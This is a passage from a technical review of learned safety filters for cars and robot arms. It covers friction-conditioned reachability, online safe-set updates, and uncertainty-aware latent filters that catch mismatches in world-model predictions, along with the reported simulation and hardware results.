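
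Engineers can avoid recomputing the set for each surface by training a single safety value function that takes the friction coefficient as an input. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) do this for a car in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*. Their function's inputs also include the shape of the track ahead and the strength of the disturbance. The car fails if its centre of gravity leaves the track. Friction changes how strongly the tyres can push the car, and therefore which states are recoverable, but not where the track's edges are.

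In simulation, they filtered a controller deliberately tuned so badly that, unfiltered, it left the track in every run. A value function trained only for a friction of 0.92 kept the car on the track at that friction, but at 0.6 and 0.4 the car left the track in every run. The version that took friction as an input had no failures at any of six levels between 0.4 and 2.0. With it, the car drove at most 2% slower than with value functions trained separately for each friction level, and the filter intervened at most 2.2 percentage points more often.

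These results assume that the filter receives the correct friction value. When Sahin and colleagues gave it a wrong value, errors of about 0.1 did no harm, but larger errors quickly caused failures.

| True friction | Friction given to the filter | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |

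Overestimating grip was much more dangerous when the road was already slippery. Underestimating it also caused failures, whereas for the braking car it only produces false alarms. Sahin and colleagues explain that the filter's cautious commands can take a car off the track when it has more grip than assumed. Assuming the worst surface is therefore not always safe for a machine that has to steer as well as stop. The milder precaution of using the lowest value within 10% of the estimated friction led to no failures, although it slowed the car at some friction levels.

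They also tested the filter on a full-size electric car, with a professional driver trying to leave the track. The car stayed inside in every session, including runs in which the filter used a friction value of 0.80, 0.85 or 1.00 on a surface they had measured at 0.92. These errors all fall within the range that was safe in simulation. The experiment shows that the filter works on a real car near its limits, but since every session took place on dry pavement, it doesn't show that the filter would work on ice.

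### Updating the set while the machine runs

The robot still needs a value for the friction or the load, which it can estimate from its own motion. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) first trains a safety policy that takes the unknown quantity as an input. While the robot runs, the method keeps a range of plausible values and simulates the policy from the current state under each of them. If the smallest clearance in any simulation is too low, the safety policy takes over. The method updates the range after each observed movement.

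In one example, a car moved at 2.0 m/s, but its speed was initially estimated at 1.8 m/s. When the safe set was based on that estimate and never updated, the car hit an obstacle. Shih and colleagues instead started with a range of 1.2 to 2.4 m/s, which made the car turn away early, and narrowing the range then let it reach its goal. When they kept the initial range throughout, the car stayed safe but missed the goal.

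They also simulated robot arms carrying unknown masses, starting close to an obstacle. With the wider range of masses, a two-link arm avoided the obstacle in 99.5% of trials when the unsafe set was updated, up from 85% with a fixed set. A three-link arm succeeded in 39.5%, up from 27.5%. Updating the set helped, but it could not make up for the difficulty of controlling that arm. Each update took between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds. Their proof of safety assumes a finite list of possible values that includes the true one.

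*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) corrects the old value function directly. Its faster method, HJ-Patch, updates only states near the edge of the safe set. If a state's value falls, the method also checks its neighbours, stopping when no values near the edge are falling. When the controls weaken or disturbances grow, it rechecks the whole edge. Each update can only remove states from the safe set, so the number of missed dangers never rises while conditions stay fixed. However, the safety guarantee holds only once the updates have converged.

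Tonkens and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that discovered obstacles as it drove. With HJ-Patch, the robot avoided a collision in nine of ten runs, while recomputing the set from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. They also used HJ-Patch to adapt to new obstacles and wind on real robots. They note that such changes are often local, so a few updates are enough.

Weaker brakes change the set at every speed. In these simulations, each update extended the look-ahead by 0.1 seconds, and one to three updates ran each second. The braking car would need roughly 150 updates, taking 50 to 150 seconds, to move its boundary for a speed of 20 m/s from 40 m to 160 m. It would have to slow down or stop until the updates finished.

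### Noticing a change that nobody has measured

These methods assume someone knows which property has changed. A latent filter has no separate number for friction or mass, so the first problem is noticing that its world model has become unreliable.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses disagreement between several networks as the warning. The method, UNISafe, trains the networks on the same recordings to predict the next latent. It measures disagreement as the entropy (a measure of spread) of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This difference stays small when the networks agree that the outcome is random. Conformal prediction sets a threshold that familiar situations rarely exceed. The filter counts anything above the threshold as a failure, so the reachability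 computation also steers the robot away from states that lead there.

This helps with unfamiliar states, where the Blocker had failed in Road Runner. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull a block from a stack, UNISafe reduced failures from 30% with an ordinary latent filter to 20%, though attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. But Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even in a situation that counts as familiar. The disagreement score depends only on the current latent and the proposed action, so it stays the same if ice changes the outcome but not the image.

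*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that checks the filter's safety estimates against later ones. Before each action, ACoFi records the critic's estimate of how safe the action is. After the action, it calculates a new estimate from the state the robot has reached. If the first estimate was higher, the difference becomes an error score, and high scores make the filter switch to the backup policy earlier.

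To decide how large a margin these errors justify, ACoFi uses adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the allowed miss rate after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and errₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit). With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the next margin, and a hit raises it by 0.01. Four hits therefore balance one miss, giving a long-run miss rate of one in five. This rate holds even if the dynamics change, because the proof doesn't depend on where the errors come from. The guarantee is weak for short runs, however, because the actual rate after T steps can differ from the target by up to 17/T, which is 17 percentage points after 100 steps.

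Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car whose speed varied randomly at each step between zero and twice the speed used in training. The safety value fell below its threshold in an average of 2.0 of about 600 steps, compared with 3.8 for a filter with a fixed threshold. But these counts rely on the learned value function, so they would miss states that the function wrongly rates as safe.

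### A car that slides past its predictions

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal show how both warnings can fail. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated Dubins car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The car entered the region and hit an obstacle whether it used an ordinary latent filter, UNISafe or ACoFi.

UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the collision, and a map of the scores showed no noticeable difference between the slippery region and the rest of the floor. All the networks had learned the normal speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction. ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the region. The critic had learned from the wrong dynamics, and its later estimates were at least as optimistic as its earlier ones. The earlier and later estimates were consistent,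 but neither matched the car's real ability to escape.

Cao and Bansal instead compare the world model's prediction with what the camera shows next. Their filter works as follows:

1. After each action, encode the new image and measure the distance between the resulting latent and the predicted one.
2. Add this error to a list of recent errors, and use adaptive conformal inference to choose a radius q from the list.
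3. Predict the next latent, ẑ, and draw a ball around it with radius q or a fixed maximum, q_max, whichever is smaller.
4. Search the ball for the latent with the lowest safety value.
5. If that value is at or below the threshold, switch to the backup policy.

When predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter behaves much like an ordinary one. In the slippery region, the prediction error rose sharply, the ball grew, and the lowest value inside it fell soon enough for the backup policy to steer away. The filter starts each run with the largest ball because it has no prediction errors to use yet. The maximum radius keeps the search away from latents that correspond to no real situation.

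In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With the world model's ordinary errors, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others. Cao and Bansal then created larger errors by changing the length of the model's time step or feeding it old images. Under these larger errors, the new filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than the ordinary filter or ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. The new filter also left more attempts unfinished, because the task policy had not learned to resume after an intervention.

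In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed recordings in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. In familiar conditions, every filter prevented many failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ordinary filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. When the images were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best.

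The replays followed recorded actions, so they could not show whether UNISafe would have stalled again. They also did not change the machine's physics, since the jerk was an unusual action and the delay affected the camera. The slippery car is therefore the only direct test of changed dynamics, and it is a simulation.

Cao and Bansal state that their filter is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. Their theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the hardware settings, it guarantees that in at least 75% of runs the error will exceed the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus the same 17/T allowance for short runs. The theorem assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a change in dynamics can break that assumption.

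A reactive filter also needs the error to appear while there is still time to respond. In the slippery region, the predicted speed was wrong from the first step. But a car coasting towards a wall at 20 m/s moves as predicted whether or not the road is icy, so its uncertainty set stays small until the car brakes and the error appears. If the filter first brakes 40 m from the wall, the error appears 120 m too late. Briefly testing the brakes more than 160 m from the wall would reveal the ice in time, and some of Sihvola's drivers reported testing the road this way when they heard that conditions were poor.
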